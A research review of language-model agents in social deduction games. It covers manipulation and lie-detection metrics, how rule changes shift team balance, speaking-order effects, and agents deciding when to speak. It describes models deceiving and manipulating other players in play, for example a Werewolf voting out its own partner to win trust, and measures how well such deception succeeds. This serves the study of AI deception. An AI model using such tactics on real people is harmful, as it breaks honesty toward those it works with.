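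In another game, Claude Opus 5.5 played the evil team against Claude Opus 4.6. The good players had correctly identified the Demon, but one evil player would inherit the role if the Demon died. This player joined the majority and proposed a test of another player's claim to be the Saint. If the game continued after the Demon's execution, the group should execute that player too. The claim was true, and executing the Saint would lose the game for the good team, but the Saint accepted the deal. The game would continue because of the inheritance, and the good players would take that as evidence that the Saint had lied.

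In one game in Foaster's logs, a Kimi K2 Werewolf used a simpler version of the first plan. It voted against its partner, who was about to be exiled anyway, so that the village would trust it the next day. In all of these cases, a villager who checked whether each claim was true would have found little wrong, because the players deceived others mainly about their motives. Patel and Foaster chose their examples, so the examples show what the models can do but not how often they do it.

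### Measuring more than wins

Song, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Survival* that a win doesn't always reflect good play, because a player can make poor decisions and still win if its teammates are strong. A Werewolf may also survive by echoing the villagers while contributing little to its own side.

Game Arena's mixed teams largely remove the effect of strong teammates, at least when results are averaged over many games. But a win rate still does not show why a model wins. Carefully tracking past votes may help as much as understanding the other players. A model that repeatedly answers in the wrong format also forfeits its turn, which can lower its win rate however good its social reasoning is.

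Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues tested whether votes were a better measure, since a good detective should vote for Werewolves, but found almost no difference between models. Every model scored about 0.65 for identifying roles and close to 1 for successful voting. They attribute this to players agreeing on a target during the debate and then voting with the group to avoid standing out. A player's vote therefore doesn't show whether they privately suspect someone else.

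For each model playing the Werewolves, Foaster measured manipulation success, the percentage of days on which the village exiled one of its own instead of a Werewolf. GPT-5 scored about 93% on both the first and second days. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 60% and then 44%, and GPT-OSS scored 14% and then 0%. The other four models scored between 40% and 53% on the first day and between 30% and 33% on the second.

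If the village exiled a player at random, the Werewolves would score 60% after a successful first attack, because three of the five remaining players would be on the village team. They would score 67% if the Witch saved the victim. Only GPT-5's Werewolves beat this baseline on the first day. Qwen3's score of 40% means that villages caught its Werewolves more often than chance would predict, not that it manipulated the village on 40% of days.

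GPT-5's first-day score is clearly above the baseline. If it comes from 28 of 30 games, the 95% interval runs from 78% to 99%. But GPT-5 faced slightly easier opponents, because it had the best village team and never played against itself. Each of the other six models played five of its 30 Werewolf games against GPT-5's village. The first-day score is a simple percentage, so unlike an Elo rating, it doesn't adjust for the strength of opponents.

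The second-day score is harder to interpret. Suppose the Witch saves the first victim, the village exiles one of its own, and the next night attack succeeds. Two Werewolves then face two other players, a position that appears in Foaster's logs. If one of the Werewolves is the mayor, they can vote together and break the tie in their favour without persuading anyone. As a Werewolf, GPT-5 almost always won the election for mayor, so its high score on the second day may partly reflect persuasion before the first night.

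*WOLF* tried to measure lying and detection directly, by marking the other players' judgements of each statement against the speaker's own label.

| Role | Statements | Labelled deceptive by the speaker | Average suspicion from others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Werewolf | 74 | 76% | 53.3% |
| Seer | 61 | 74% | 55.1% |
| Villager | 150 | 71% | 47.9% |
| Doctor | 39 | 69% | 60.8% |

Werewolves have to hide their role and ordinary Villagers have nothing to hide, so a good measure of lying should separate the two, but these labels barely do. *WOLF* reports that Villagers often labelled hedging and cautious omissions as deceptive. The models seem to have used "deceptive" so broadly that it covered most of what anyone said.

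This problem also affects the detection scores. By the published counts, players flagged 57% of the statements that speakers had labelled deceptive, but also 44% of those labelled honest. When a random statement labelled deceptive was compared with a random one labelled honest, the deceptive one had attracted more suspicion 55% to 58% of the time, depending on the role. Guessing would give 50%. These results could mean that the models detect lies poorly or that the labels are inaccurate.

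Several of *WOLF*'s figures also conflict. The summary gives the Werewolves' rate of deception as 31% of turns, while the table above gives it as 76% of statements. The summary counts 7,320 statements from 100 games, but the table's counts for each role add up to 324, about ten games' worth at the reported average of 32.4 per game. The paper concludes that players catch fabrications more reliably than omissions, but it reports that they flagged 40% of fabrications and 58% of omissions.

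In the paper's most encouraging finding, suspicion of Werewolves rose from 52% to 62% during a game, while suspicion of Villagers and the Doctor stayed near 45%. The Doctor's figure is hard to reconcile with its average of 60.8%. Checking factual claims against the software's record of roles would label outright lies more reliably, but not omissions.

Song and colleagues use skilled human players as the standard. They transcribed more than 80 games from *Panda Kill*, a televised Werewolf show, and picked out decisive moments involving the most valuable player on the winning side. A model receives the information that this player had and chooses among several moves, and the player's actual move counts as correct. A separate test compares the model's vote with the player's.

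About half of the models scored below 0.50. That may be much better than it looks, because one published question has nine options and guessing would score 0.11 on it. The objection behind the method also partly applies to the method itself, because it takes its correct answers from players whose team won. The test would count a different move as wrong even if it were just as good. Choosing the best line from a list is also easier than thinking of it in the middle of an argument.

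### Which findings from 2024 recur

Bailis and colleagues reported an even balance between the teams, but in *WOLF*, which has the same eight roles and a similar form of bidding, werewolves won 70 of 100 games. The village won 10, and 20 ended without a declared winner. Unless the village was ahead in most of the unfinished games, it did worse than the 23% win rate expected if players were exiled at random. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues instead found that the village won most self-play games, by a margin that depended on the rules.

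A formal style no longer looks like the weakness it seemed to be in GPT-4's Werewolves. GPT-5 is even more formal, asking players for numbered lists of suspects, exact quotations and a policy for breaking ties. In Foaster's games, this made its Werewolves look like responsible leaders. In one game, a Grok 4 player with the Witch's role defended a GPT-5 Werewolf called Charlie, arguing that "Charlie's structure is helping the village", and wanted to exile the real Seer. Either the newer models respond differently to formality, or GPT-4's vagueness did more harm than its tone.

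The Seer's difficulty in persuading the village does recur. In another of Foaster's games, the Seer, Iris, announced on the first day that the mayor, Katia, was a Werewolf. Two GPT-OSS players, one of them the Witch, replied that there was no concrete evidence yet, then voted to exile Iris without requiring the same proof against her. Two models also did poorly as the Seer in Game Arena, which suggests that the problem extends beyond a few chosen examples.

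One of Foaster's games also resembles the 2024 debate in which the Doctor turned against Derek only after Tyler had backed the Seer. After each message, Foaster asked the players how willing they were, from 0 to 100%, to exile a Werewolf called Nina. This measured their confidence, which Werewolf Arena's synthetic votes did not. The Seer, Eve, had privately identified Nina but based her public case only on the election for mayor. Suspicion then rose slowly and stalled when Nina and her partner replied. After Bob, another player, committed to voting for Nina, Hugo's figure rose from 73% to 85% and Liam's from 70% to 80%. A second player's public commitment may again have mattered, though this is one game and answers to a repeated question can drift on their own.

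No company has kept the lead. Gemini 1.5 Pro beat GPT-4 in 2024, GPT-5 finished well ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro then finished ahead of GPT-5.2. In Blood on the Clocktower, an OpenAI model led again. Gemini 2.5 Pro resembled the 2024 description of Gemini 1.5 Pro, placing second as the village but well behind GPT-5 as the Werewolves. That pattern did not continue with Gemini 3 Pro, which was strong in every role.

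*WOLF* started from the hypothesis that models' ability to deceive grows faster than their ability to detect deception. It does not compare weaker models with stronger ones, so its data cannot test this. The Clocktower matches give some reason to doubt it. Blanco reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were almost equally good at lying, and that OpenAI's advantage came from the good team, where its models were more sceptical of isolated evidence. Foaster's models, excluding GPT-5, also differ more when playing as the village (a range of 330 points) than as the Werewolves (237 points). Recent gains may therefore come at least as much from better detection as from better lying.

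### Comparing rankings across speaking rules

Each speaking rule rewards different abilities. Under bidding, a model benefits from recognising when a turn is valuable and bidding enough to get it. That skill matters much less when two turns are guaranteed, and a model that tends to bid too low loses nothing. Players don't compete for turns under Foaster's rule, but they can pass, so they still have some choice about timing. In one game, a Gemini 2.5 Pro player made a strong case against the mayor and then stayed silent, reasoning privately that another speech might put off an undecided player.

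Other rules matter too. GPT-5's strategy in Foaster's games began with winning the election for mayor, a role that does not exist in Werewolf Arena or Game Arena. It is unknown how much of its lead would remain without that role.

The size of a lead also depends on how many seats each model controls. Suppose that replacing one villager with a better model raises the village's chance of winning from 50% to 54%. If the effects add up on the log-odds scale, replacing all six members of the village team would raise it to about 72%. Game Arena measures the effect of replacing one player, while Foaster and Patel measure differences between whole teams, so a gap of seven points in Game Arena can't be compared directly with a 92% win rate in Blood on the Clocktower. Elo ratings from separate tournaments are not comparable either, because each rating is relative to the other models in its pool.

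Skill at one game of hidden information does not necessarily carry over to another. Game Arena also held a poker tournament, in which players can bluff through their bets but do not talk. GPT-5.2 came first. Gemini 3 Pro, the best Werewolf player, came eighth out of ten and lost more than it won.

Only Grok 4, which Foaster later added to its ratings, and GPT-5 mini appear in both Foaster's results and Game Arena's Werewolf ranking. Grok 4 is ahead in both, but one pair in the same order is very little evidence that the two rankings agree. To find out how much the speaking rule affects a ranking, researchers would have to run the same models under each rule and keep the rest of the game the same.

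## How the rules shift the balance between the teams

Small changes to the rules of Werewolf can change which team usually wins, even when the same model plays every role. The voting rule affects how often the village exiles anyone, and limits on the Doctor affect how long a Seer can survive after speaking out. Researchers have measured some of these effects, but nobody has yet separated the effect of bidding from those of the other rules.

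### Random votes and the 1.2% figure

In the 100,000 games without discussion that Bailis and colleagues simulated, the village won only 1.2%. A short program made every choice at random:

1. At night, the Werewolves attack a random member of the village team. The Doctor protects a random living player, and the victim survives if the two choices match.
2. By day, each village player votes for a random other player, and each Werewolf votes for a random member of the village team.
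3. A player who receives more than half of the votes leaves the game. If nobody does, the day ends without an exile.

A direct calculation from these steps also gives about 1.2%, which confirms the figure. It depends mainly on the majority rule in step 3. Seven players usually vote on the first day, and four of them have to choose the same name to remove a player. With random votes, that happens 6.1% of the time, and about nine times out of ten the player removed is on the village team, so a Werewolf is removed on only 0.67% of first days.

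A comparison of three ways to choose on the first day shows that the Werewolves' refusal to vote for each other has a smaller effect.

| How the group chooses | Chance of exiling a Werewolf |
|---|---|
| One player at random, with an exile guaranteed | 28.6% |
| Random votes by everyone, with a majority required | 1.7% |
| The same, but Werewolves never vote for each other | 0.7% |

Most simulated villages therefore exile nobody for several days while the Werewolves keep killing.

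A village that exiled someone at random every day would do far better, even without a Doctor. Its 23% chance of winning, given earlier, combines two cases.

- **If the first exile removes a Werewolf,** the next night leaves four village players and one Werewolf. The village wins that day with probability 1/5. If it misses, two village players and the Werewolf remain after another night, and the village has a last chance of 1/3. Its overall chance from this position is 1/5 + 4/5 × 1/3 = 7/15.
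- **If the first exile removes a village player,** the next night leaves three village players and two Werewolves. The village now has to be right twice in a row, with probability 2/5 × 1/3 = 2/15.

Weighting these cases by 2/7 and 5/7 gives the 23%. These players know no more than the ones in the simulation and do better only because they always settle on a name. They could do this with the random-number method that Braverman and colleagues described.

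The 1.2% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how much discussion helps language models. *SocialGym* tested this more directly by removing discussion from its Werewolf game and leaving the votes and special powers unchanged. The Werewolves' win rate rose from 56% to 73%, so villages without discussion still won roughly a quarter of their games. Some models depended on discussion much more than others. Villages played by GPT-5 mini won 96% of games with discussion and 30% without it.

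Private reasoning did not make up for the loss of discussion. When players could reason but not talk, the Werewolves still won 69% of games, and GPT-5 mini's villages won just 22%. Discussion therefore seems to help because players hear each other, not because they get extra time to think.

### A Seer whom everyone believes

Bailis and colleagues also ran the simulation with a Seer, who investigates one living player after each night's attack. If the Seer finds a Werewolf, the other players immediately believe the Seer and exile that Werewolf without a vote. Bailis and colleagues report that the village wins 100% of games under these rules.

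The algorithm as printed cannot produce that result. On the first night, the Werewolves attack the Seer with probability 1/6, and the Doctor protects someone else with probability 7/8. In about 15% of games (1/6 × 7/8), the Seer therefore dies before investigating anyone. Those games continue with random votes, and the village loses nearly all of them.

The village wins about 47% of games when the printed algorithm is followed through the later nights. The Seer often finds one Werewolf but dies before finding the other, so the village votes at random again. The program that produced the 100% figure may have differed from the printed version.

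A trusted Seer still raises the village's chances of winning from about 1% to 47%. But neither team plays sensibly in this simulation. The Werewolves keep choosing victims at random even after the Seer has exposed one of them, and they never pretend to be the Seer. The village may exile a player whom the Seer has found innocent. So 47% is not a reliable estimate of the village's chances with a trusted Seer in a real game either.

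### Game Arena's four sets of rules

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues tested how changing the rules affects the balance between the teams. Gemini 3 Pro played all eight roles in 500 games under each of four sets of rules. The researchers wanted a fair version for Game Arena's Werewolf tournament and chose the one they call "balanced".

| Rule | Standard | No self-protection | Fixed order | Balanced |
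|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaking order | Random first speaker | Random first speaker | Fixed | Rotates daily |
| Voting order | Random first voter | Random first voter | Fixed | Rotates |
| After a tied vote | Random choice | Random choice | Nobody leaves | Nobody leaves |
| Doctor may protect itself | Yes | No | No | No |
| Doctor may protect the same player two nights in a row | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
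| Village win rate | 73.4% | 72.4% | 60.6% | 56.7% |
| 95% interval | 69.5–77.3% | 68.5–76.3% | 56.3–64.9% | 52.4–61.0% |

The voting order and the tie rule apply both to the daytime vote and to the Werewolves' choice of victim.

Only the first change tests a single rule. When the Doctor could not protect itself, the village's win rate was one percentage point lower, a difference well within the range of chance.

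The next step produced the only clear drop, from 72.4% to 60.6%. It changed the speaking order, the voting order and the treatment of ties at once, and any of these changes could have helped the Werewolves. Players vote one after another in Game Arena, so the voting order matters for the same reason as the speaking order. Later voters know how earlier ones voted and can join them.

The last step changed both orders again and stopped the Doctor from protecting the same player on consecutive nights. The village's win rate fell by 3.9 points, but the interval for the difference runs from a loss of about 10 points to a gain of about 2. Even if the drop is real, the rules changed together, so their effects can't be separated. Rotation might have helped the village while the limit on the Doctor hurt it more. The experiment therefore does not establish whether speaking order alone has any effect.

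The tie rule could plausibly explain part of the larger drop. Suppose a village exiles players at random, but the first day's vote ties and nobody is exiled. After another night, four village players face two Werewolves. If every later day ends in a random exile, the village's chance of winning is 1/3 × 1/4, or about 8%, compared with 23% if the first day had also ended in one.

At roughly 15 points per missed exile, first-day ties would have to occur in about four games in five to explain the whole 12-point drop. That seems unlikely, because Gemini and the other models in Game Arena usually agreed on a target before voting. However, a missed exile may hurt the village more when the Seer has identified a Werewolf. The tie rule can also help the village at night, because the Werewolves lose their attack if their own votes tie. Counting the ties in the published game logs would narrow down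 the explanation.

### The Seer and the Doctor

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues attribute the village's advantage under the standard rules to a simple strategy in which the Seer reveals its role immediately and the Doctor protects the Seer every night. The Seer can then keep investigating and reporting while the Doctor stays hidden.

This largely removes the Seer's dilemma, because the Werewolves have to kill the Doctor before they can kill the Seer. Suppose both survive the first night and the village exiles nobody the next day. That leaves the Seer and four other village players, including the Doctor. If the Werewolves attack one of those four at random on the second night, they have a three in four chance of missing the Doctor, in which case the Seer is also safe on the third night.

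The strategy also explains why letting Doctors protect themselves made so little difference, since a Doctor who guards the Seer every night never uses that option.

If the rules ban consecutive protection, a Doctor that guards the Seer on the second night has to guard someone else on the third, and the Werewolves know this. The village can therefore lose a third investigation, which would have noticeably raised the Seer's chance of having found a Werewolf.

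Not every Werewolf benchmark applies this ban. *WereWolf-Plus* (Xia, Song and colleagues, 2025) includes it in its version of the game and notes that DSGBench, an earlier platform, did not enforce it. Two benchmarks with the same roles can therefore give the village quite different chances of winning.

The strategy is strong, but the Werewolves still won more than a quarter of the standard games. A Werewolf can also claim to be the Seer, and the Doctor must then decide whom to believe. Knowing how often Gemini's Werewolves tried this would help explain why the village did not win more often.

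### Was the 2024 game balanced?

Werewolf Arena's rules appear to allow the same strategy. Bailis and colleagues mention no limits on whom the Doctor may protect, and the Doctor in their simulation can choose itself or repeat an earlier choice. In this respect, their game resembles Game Arena's lopsided standard version. But it requires a majority vote to exile a player, which makes Werewolves harder to remove. We therefore can't infer from Game Arena's results how often Gemini 3 Pro's village would win under the 2024 rules.

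The 2024 models probably did not have as large a village advantage as Gemini 3 Pro had under the standard rules. For five of the six models, the village won two or three of the five self-play games. At least five of the six would land in that range only about 3% of the time if every model's village had a true win rate of 73.4%, compared with about 27% of the time if the true rate were 50%.

But a game that is balanced for one generation of models may not stay balanced for the next. GPT-4's Seers waited until the third debate, on average, to reveal their role, so they could not have been using a strategy that depends on revealing it immediately. Stronger models might discover that strategy under the same rules. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues acknowledge that the baseline win rate varies with the model and strategy used for self-play, and treat their figures as a guide to the relative effects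 of the rules.

The 2024 claim that the game is balanced thus applies, at most, to the models that played. Anyone who uses Werewolf Arena with newer models would need to check the balance again. If the village's true win rate were 73%, about 34 self-play games would give an 80% chance of detecting the imbalance. Smaller imbalances would take many more games to detect.

### Hearing others before speaking

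Huang and Xiao provide the closest test of how a speaking rule affects the balance in a hidden-role game. They compared the rules using the same role assignments, so that no rule could benefit from a lucky distribution of roles. Players either took turns speaking, wrote their statements simultaneously or did not talk at all. The player with the most votes always left the game, so players could not avoid an elimination by splitting the vote.

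In games with 16 players, the researchers estimated how many mafia members would give each side an even chance.

| Form of discussion | Mafia members for an even game |
|---|---|
| Random elimination, calculated exactly | 2.59 |
| Simultaneous statements | 3.73 |
| No discussion | 2.35 |
| Taking turns | 2.23 |

With simultaneous statements, the citizens could cope with about one and a half more mafia members than when they took turns. They did better with simultaneous statements than with silence in all nine combinations of group size and mafia size, but taking turns was clearly better than silence in only three, so discussion does not automatically help the majority.

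The silent groups never did better than random elimination, and in six combinations they did worse. With five mafia members among 16 players, the silent citizens won 2.8% of games. Huang and Xiao suggest that the mafia used the public voting record to coordinate and chose its night victims well, but they did not test these explanations separately.

The players' first games may explain why taking turns helped so little. The players were Claude Haiku 4.5 agents that normally carried notes from one game to the next, but they had none yet. When everyone wrote simultaneously, 91% of the citizens' opening statements said the speaker was a citizen, compared with 30% of the mafia's. A missing declaration was therefore a useful clue, and the first vote removed a mafia member in 13 of 23 games, compared with about four expected from random elimination.

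When the players took turns, the mafia could copy the citizens. 2% of mafia members claimed to be citizens when nobody before them had, but 39% did after three others had. The first vote removed a mafia member in one of 23 games. In another 40 games without notes, it did so four times, compared with 7.5 expected by chance.

This clue may be unusual. The citizens largely stopped making the declaration after a game or two, once they had notes from earlier games, and a different model might never make it. But any liar who hears honest players first can imitate them. Bidding allows this, because a Werewolf can bid 0, listen to several villagers and then bid high. The most important difference between speaking rules in this experiment was whether players could hear one another before speaking, and both bidding and a fixed order let them do so.

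### The effect of speaking first

The first speaker was voted out at 1.66 times the expected rate. Huang and Xiao chose the starting seat at random, so the higher risk must come from speaking first. In a 16-player game, speaking first would raise a player's risk of being voted out on the first day from about 6% to 10%.

Speaking first was riskier for citizens than for the mafia. Citizens who opened the discussion were voted out at 1.72 times the expected rate, compared with 1.25 times for mafia members. At night, the mafia killed the first speaker at 1.33 times the expected rate and the last speaker at 1.41 times. Opening a debate may therefore be less risky for a Werewolf than for a villager.

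It is unclear how much of this carries over to Werewolf Arena. The first speaker in the Mafia games had no choice about speaking, so going first revealed nothing about them. A player who wins the opening turn by bidding has chosen to speak, which others may find helpful or suspicious.

In a cooperative debate, speaking first can bring influence instead of suspicion. In *When Order Matters*, two copies of a weaker model and one stronger model discussed 798 multiple-choice questions over four rounds and then decided by majority. The researchers tested ten pairs of models and changed only whether the stronger one spoke before or after the weaker two.

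On questions where the two models had given different answers on their own and the debate ended with one of those answers, the stronger model prevailed 79.8% of the time when it spoke first, but only 58.8% when it spoke last. Speaking order had a much smaller effect on accuracy. The group answered 68.8% of all questions correctly when the stronger model went first and 66.4% when it went last.

How agreeable the debaters were also mattered. When the stronger model spoke last, instructions to be less agreeable restored nearly half of the influence it had lost. A Seer who speaks late might likewise persuade the village by insisting on its findings, although this could also attract suspicion.

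Human judges can favour the first speaker too. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), judges had to choose the correct side in two-sided debates. They were right 63% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In the 72 judgements where no one deliberately tried to exploit a bias, the figures were 75% and 32%, which means the judges picked the first speaker about seven times in ten, whichever side was right.

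Speaking later can help when a speaker needs to know what the others want. *AI Tour Meeting* (2026) had language-model agents plan group trips in 50 meetings, each repeated so that every participant spoke first, second and third. Speaking order made no significant difference when the participants had similar preferences. When their preferences conflicted, the group accepted the second and third speakers' proposals more often, probably because those speakers had learned what the others would accept.

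A Werewolf debate combines these situations, because an early accusation may influence the whole discussion, while a later speaker knows more about whom the group is willing to exile. We therefore cannot infer which team gains from speaking first from the results of cooperative debates and travel planning.

Some versions of Werewolf let a player control the speaking order. In *WereWolf-Plus*, the players elect a sheriff who decides who speaks when. The sheriff's vote also counts as one and a half votes, and after the first vote the sheriff recommends a target and calls a second one. Xia and colleagues compared models in eight-player games with a sheriff and in 12-player games without one, so their results don't isolate the effect of speaking order either. The sheriff's recommendation rarely changed anyone's vote, apparently because most players had already made up their minds. In the basic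 eight-player games, fewer than 6% of votes moved to the recommended player for any pairing of models.

### A test that isolates bidding

Comparing bidding with a fixed speaking order would show whether the choice matters, but not why. Bidding gives some players more turns than others and lets an accused player reply sooner. It also makes every agent reason privately before each turn, which could improve its next statement even if the bids didn't affect who spoke.

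A better experiment would start several debates from the same morning, with the same roles, night victim and result from the Seer's investigation. One model would play every role, and each debate would have eight turns followed by a simultaneous vote. The agents would bid in every debate, so that they all did the same private reasoning, but only some debates would use the bids to choose the next speaker.

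| Speaking rule | Who speaks next | What comparing it with bidding would show |
|---|---|---|
| Bidding | The highest bidder, under the original tie rule | – |
| Rotating order | The next player around the table | The overall effect of bidding |
| Replayed order | The order from another bidding debate that began the same morning | Whether it matters that bids respond to the current debate |
| Right of reply | A player just mentioned, or a random player if there is none | Whether bids add anything to a chance to answer |

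The replayed order is the most informative control. It gives each role the same number of turns as in a real bidding debate, in the same sequence. But the order no longer depends on what players say, so an accused player might have to wait while someone with nothing to add speaks. If villages did just as well under this rule, the benefit of bidding would come from how it distributes turns among the roles, not from agents choosing good moments to speak.

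The researchers should analyse mornings on which the Seer has found a Werewolf separately from the others, because an average over all mornings could hide two opposite effects. When the Seer has found a Werewolf, bidding could help the village by letting the Seer speak early, but it could also let both Werewolves rush to answer, as Ginger and Jackson did. On the other mornings, the Seer has no Werewolf to name, so any advantage would have to come from ordinary discussion.

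The main result should be how often the village exiles a Werewolf. If it did so in 30% of first-day debates under one rule and 40% under another, about 350 debates under each rule would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Complete games would show whether a better first day leads to more wins, but they cost more to run. Detecting a rise in the village's win rate from 50% to 60% would take about 390 games per rule, and detecting a rise to 55% would take about 1,570. Detecting a difference as small as the one between Game Arena's last two sets of rules would take about 2,500.

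A second experiment could hold the statements constant, as Tanaka and colleagues suggest. The researchers would pause a debate before a turn, collect the bids and have every player write the statement it would make. They would then make two copies of the debate, adding the highest bidder's statement to one and a randomly chosen player's statement to the other. Polling the players several times in each copy would show which statement moved more votes towards a Werewolf, and averaging the polls would reduce random variation.

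This would measure the value of giving one turn to the highest bidder, without changing what anyone had already said or planned to say. It would miss delayed effects, such as a statement that prompts a revealing answer two turns later, so the researchers should also run both copies until the vote.

Game Arena's researchers could answer the simpler question about speaking order with very little new work. Their software lets them swap the forms of discussion and voting, so they could keep the balanced rules and change only the speaking order. With 500 games under each order, they would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about nine percentage points in the village's win rate.

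## Experiments on when an agent should speak

Agents in Werewolf Arena compete for turns, but other researchers have removed turns and let agents send a message whenever they choose, as people do in a group chat. These experiments test whether models can judge when to speak, and examine what other players infer from talk and silence.

### An agent that tracks how much it talks

*Time to Talk* put one language-model agent into each of 21 online Mafia games with people, who knew that one player was an AI but not which one. The agent used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, as both a scheduler and a generator. The scheduler read the chat, including the time of each message, and answered either "wait" or "send". If it answered "send", the generator wrote a short, casual message; otherwise, the scheduler soon ran again.

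The scheduler's prompt depended on the agent's share of the messages. With *n* players left, an agent that had sent less than 1/*n* of the messages got a prompt to be as talkative as the others, and one that had sent more got a prompt to let others have their turn. With eight players left, for example, 3 of the first 40 messages would be below an equal share and 6 would be above it. Before posting, the agent waited about one second per word to imitate typing, and it ignored anything that arrived in the meantime.

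The agent sent an average of 4.28 messages per day phase, compared with 4.54 for the people. This is weak evidence that it chose good times to speak, because the prompt steered it towards an equal share of the messages anyway. The gaps between messages are somewhat better evidence. Their distribution was close to the human one, although the simulated typing also affected it.

After the games, 59.6% of the people correctly identified the agent. With about eight players per game, random guessing among the other players would be right only about 15% of the time, though *Time to Talk* stresses that more than 40% of the people did not identify the agent. The agent's wording probably helped people identify it more than its timing did. Its messages averaged 10.7 words, compared with 4.2 for the people. Once they knew which player it was, people rated its timing 3.19 out of 5, higher than the relevance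 of its messages (2.99) or its similarity to a human (2.63).

### Why the most talkative players go

*Time to Talk* also ranked the players by how many messages they sent each day. The group voted out the most talkative player more often than a player of any other rank. This pattern would fit GPT-4's Werewolves, who talked more than Gemini's and apparently lost more often.

But the correlation does not prove that talking causes exile because, as with those Werewolves, suspicion may have come first. Suppose everyone has sent four messages when the group accuses one player, who sends three more in reply. That player ends the day as the most talkative, even though nobody objected to how much they talked.

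What talkative players say may matter too. Someone who accuses three people in one day will send many messages and also antagonize three players. The sample is also small, because 21 games of this length contain only about 50 to 60 daytime votes, and many people played more than once.

Counting only the messages sent before the first accusation would remove the effect of self-defence. An experiment would be better, and the scheduler makes one easy to run. Researchers could randomly set the agent's target at half or double an equal share of the messages, leave the generator unchanged and compare how often people vote the agent out at each setting. A talkative agent would also give people more chances to recognise it as the AI, so researchers would need to ask voters for their reasons or run some games with agents only.

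The study uses Mafia partly because complete silence can look as suspicious as constant talk, but it reports a peak in exiles only among the most talkative players.

### A contest with two speaking rules

AIWolfDial, an international contest for agents that play Werewolf, offered two tracks in 2026.

| Track | Who decides when an agent speaks | Village sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Turn-Based | The server, which calls on each agent | 5 or 9 players |
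| Anytime Utterance | The agent, up to four messages a day | 5 players |

In the Turn-Based Track, every surviving agent gets one chance to speak per cycle, and the server draws a new order for each cycle. In a five-player game, an agent may therefore speak twice in a row or wait while the others speak eight times. The 2025 AIWolfDial rules let an agent answer "Skip" to pass, or "Over" to say nothing more that day. An agent can therefore stay silent, but the server determines when it can speak.

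In the Anytime Utterance Track, agents see messages as they arrive during a ten-minute discussion, and each agent can send at most four. Each message an agent sends leaves it with fewer for later, whereas a bid in Werewolf Arena does not limit later bids. An agent that uses all four in the first three minutes cannot answer a later accusation. A player who is silent near the end of the day may have run out of messages, which the others can check by counting.

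Limiting talk may not hurt the village. The 2026 survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* reports that in the 70-player Mafia games run by Huang and Xiao, agents that read eight statements a day were worse at identifying the mafia than agents that could not talk.

Giving every agent a turn does not guarantee a conversation either. In *AIWolfDial 2025*, Kano, Watanabe and colleagues (2025) reviewed the previous year's entirely turn-based contest and found that many remarks aimed at a particular player went unanswered. Some agents said "It's quiet" before the first turn of the day, when nobody had yet had a chance to speak.

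### Forming a thought before deciding to speak

Tanaka and colleagues built an agent for the Anytime Utterance Track using a method they call Adversarial Inner Thoughts, which they published in October 2026. The agent first works out what it might say, then decides whether it is worth saying. They adapted the method from *Proactive Conversational Agents with Inner Thoughts* (2025), which models an agent's motivation to speak instead of predicting who will speak next.

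The process has five steps:

1. A new message, or ten seconds of silence, prompts the agent to think.
2. The agent retrieves the notes and earlier thoughts most relevant to the latest message.
3. It forms four candidate thoughts. One is a quick reaction, and the other three take account of the whole conversation and the state of the game. Each is a short plan, such as asking a player to justify a vote, rather than a finished message.
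4. A language model scores each thought from 1 to 5. It weighs whether the thought is relevant, natural, timely, informative and useful to the agent's team, and whether it risks giving away a secret.
5. The agent judges whose turn it is to speak and compares its best considered thought with a threshold.

| Whose turn it is | When the agent speaks |
|---|---|
| The agent's own | Always |
| Nobody's in particular | If the best considered thought scores at least 4.0 |
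| Another player's | If the best considered thought scores at least 4.3 |

The higher threshold means the agent needs a better reason to interrupt. If no considered thought scores high enough, the agent sometimes voices its quick reaction instead, which prevents long silences. Tanaka and colleagues chose the thresholds by trial and error and did not search systematically for the best values.

Fixed rules override the process at some important moments. Every agent saves its last message of the day to announce its vote, and the Seer always reports its result at the start of the day. Because the designers decided in advance that the Seer should speak early, the method doesn't test whether an agent can resolve the Seer's dilemma.

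### How people rated the agents

Tanaka and colleagues generated 60 five-player games in Japanese, 30 with the full method and 30 with a simpler baseline. The baseline agents also judged whose turn it was. They spoke when it was their turn, normally stayed silent when it was someone else's, and spoke with 30% probability when the turn was open. Ten people each watched replays of three games of each kind and rated the dialogue from 1 to 7.

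| Quality rated | Adversarial Inner Thoughts | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Resemblance to human conversation | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| Coherence | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Engagement | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| Appropriate timing of speech and silence | 3.9 | 3.3 |
| Initiative | 4.9 | 4.6 |
| Adaptability | 4.3 | 4.0 |

The full method had the higher mean on all six scales, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The smallest *p*-value was 0.121, for engagement. Four people said the baseline games felt more natural and human-like, three chose the full method and three saw no difference.

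The six higher means are weaker evidence than six independent results would be, because the same ten people gave all the ratings, and someone who enjoyed a game would probably rate it highly on several scales. Ten raters are also too few to detect a modest improvement reliably, so the results are consistent with the method helping somewhat or making no difference.

Even a clear preference for the full method would not have shown that its timing was better, because the method also affects what the agents say. Some raters praised the concrete reasoning in its arguments. In a fairer baseline, agents would form and score the same thoughts but ignore the scores when deciding whether to speak. Researchers would also have to compare how often the village caught the Werewolf, since the raters judged only the quality of the dialogue.

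### When a delay looks like guilt

The most common complaint about the full method was that players did not answer questions. One rater noticed this "even when it was their chance to clear suspicion". Tanaka and colleagues attribute this to the method's slowness. It needs five requests to a language model for each message, while the baseline needs two, so the moment to reply may pass before the agent is ready. They suggest a shorter process for agents that someone has just addressed.

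In one of their examples, three players are left, and a Werewolf called George responds to a pause by preparing a question for Mio. Shion asks George to explain his position and say whom he will vote for 0.2 seconds before George's message appears. In the log, George seems to dodge Shion's question, but he had written his message without seeing it. George was guilty, but an innocent player could look just as evasive.

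Kano and colleagues saw the same failure to respond in turn-based games, so delay is probably not the only cause. Their contest also had a one-minute time limit, after which the server treated an agent as not having responded. A slow connection could therefore keep an agent from submitting a good answer in time.

The timing of people's speech can be a clue that they are lying. *Speech timing cues reveal deceptive speech in social deduction board games* used recordings of people playing Secret Hitler, another game in which an informed minority hides among the other players. A person may pause because inventing a lie takes effort, but an agent's pause also depends on its software, prompt length and server load. Other players would have to know the agent's usual speed to learn anything from a delay.

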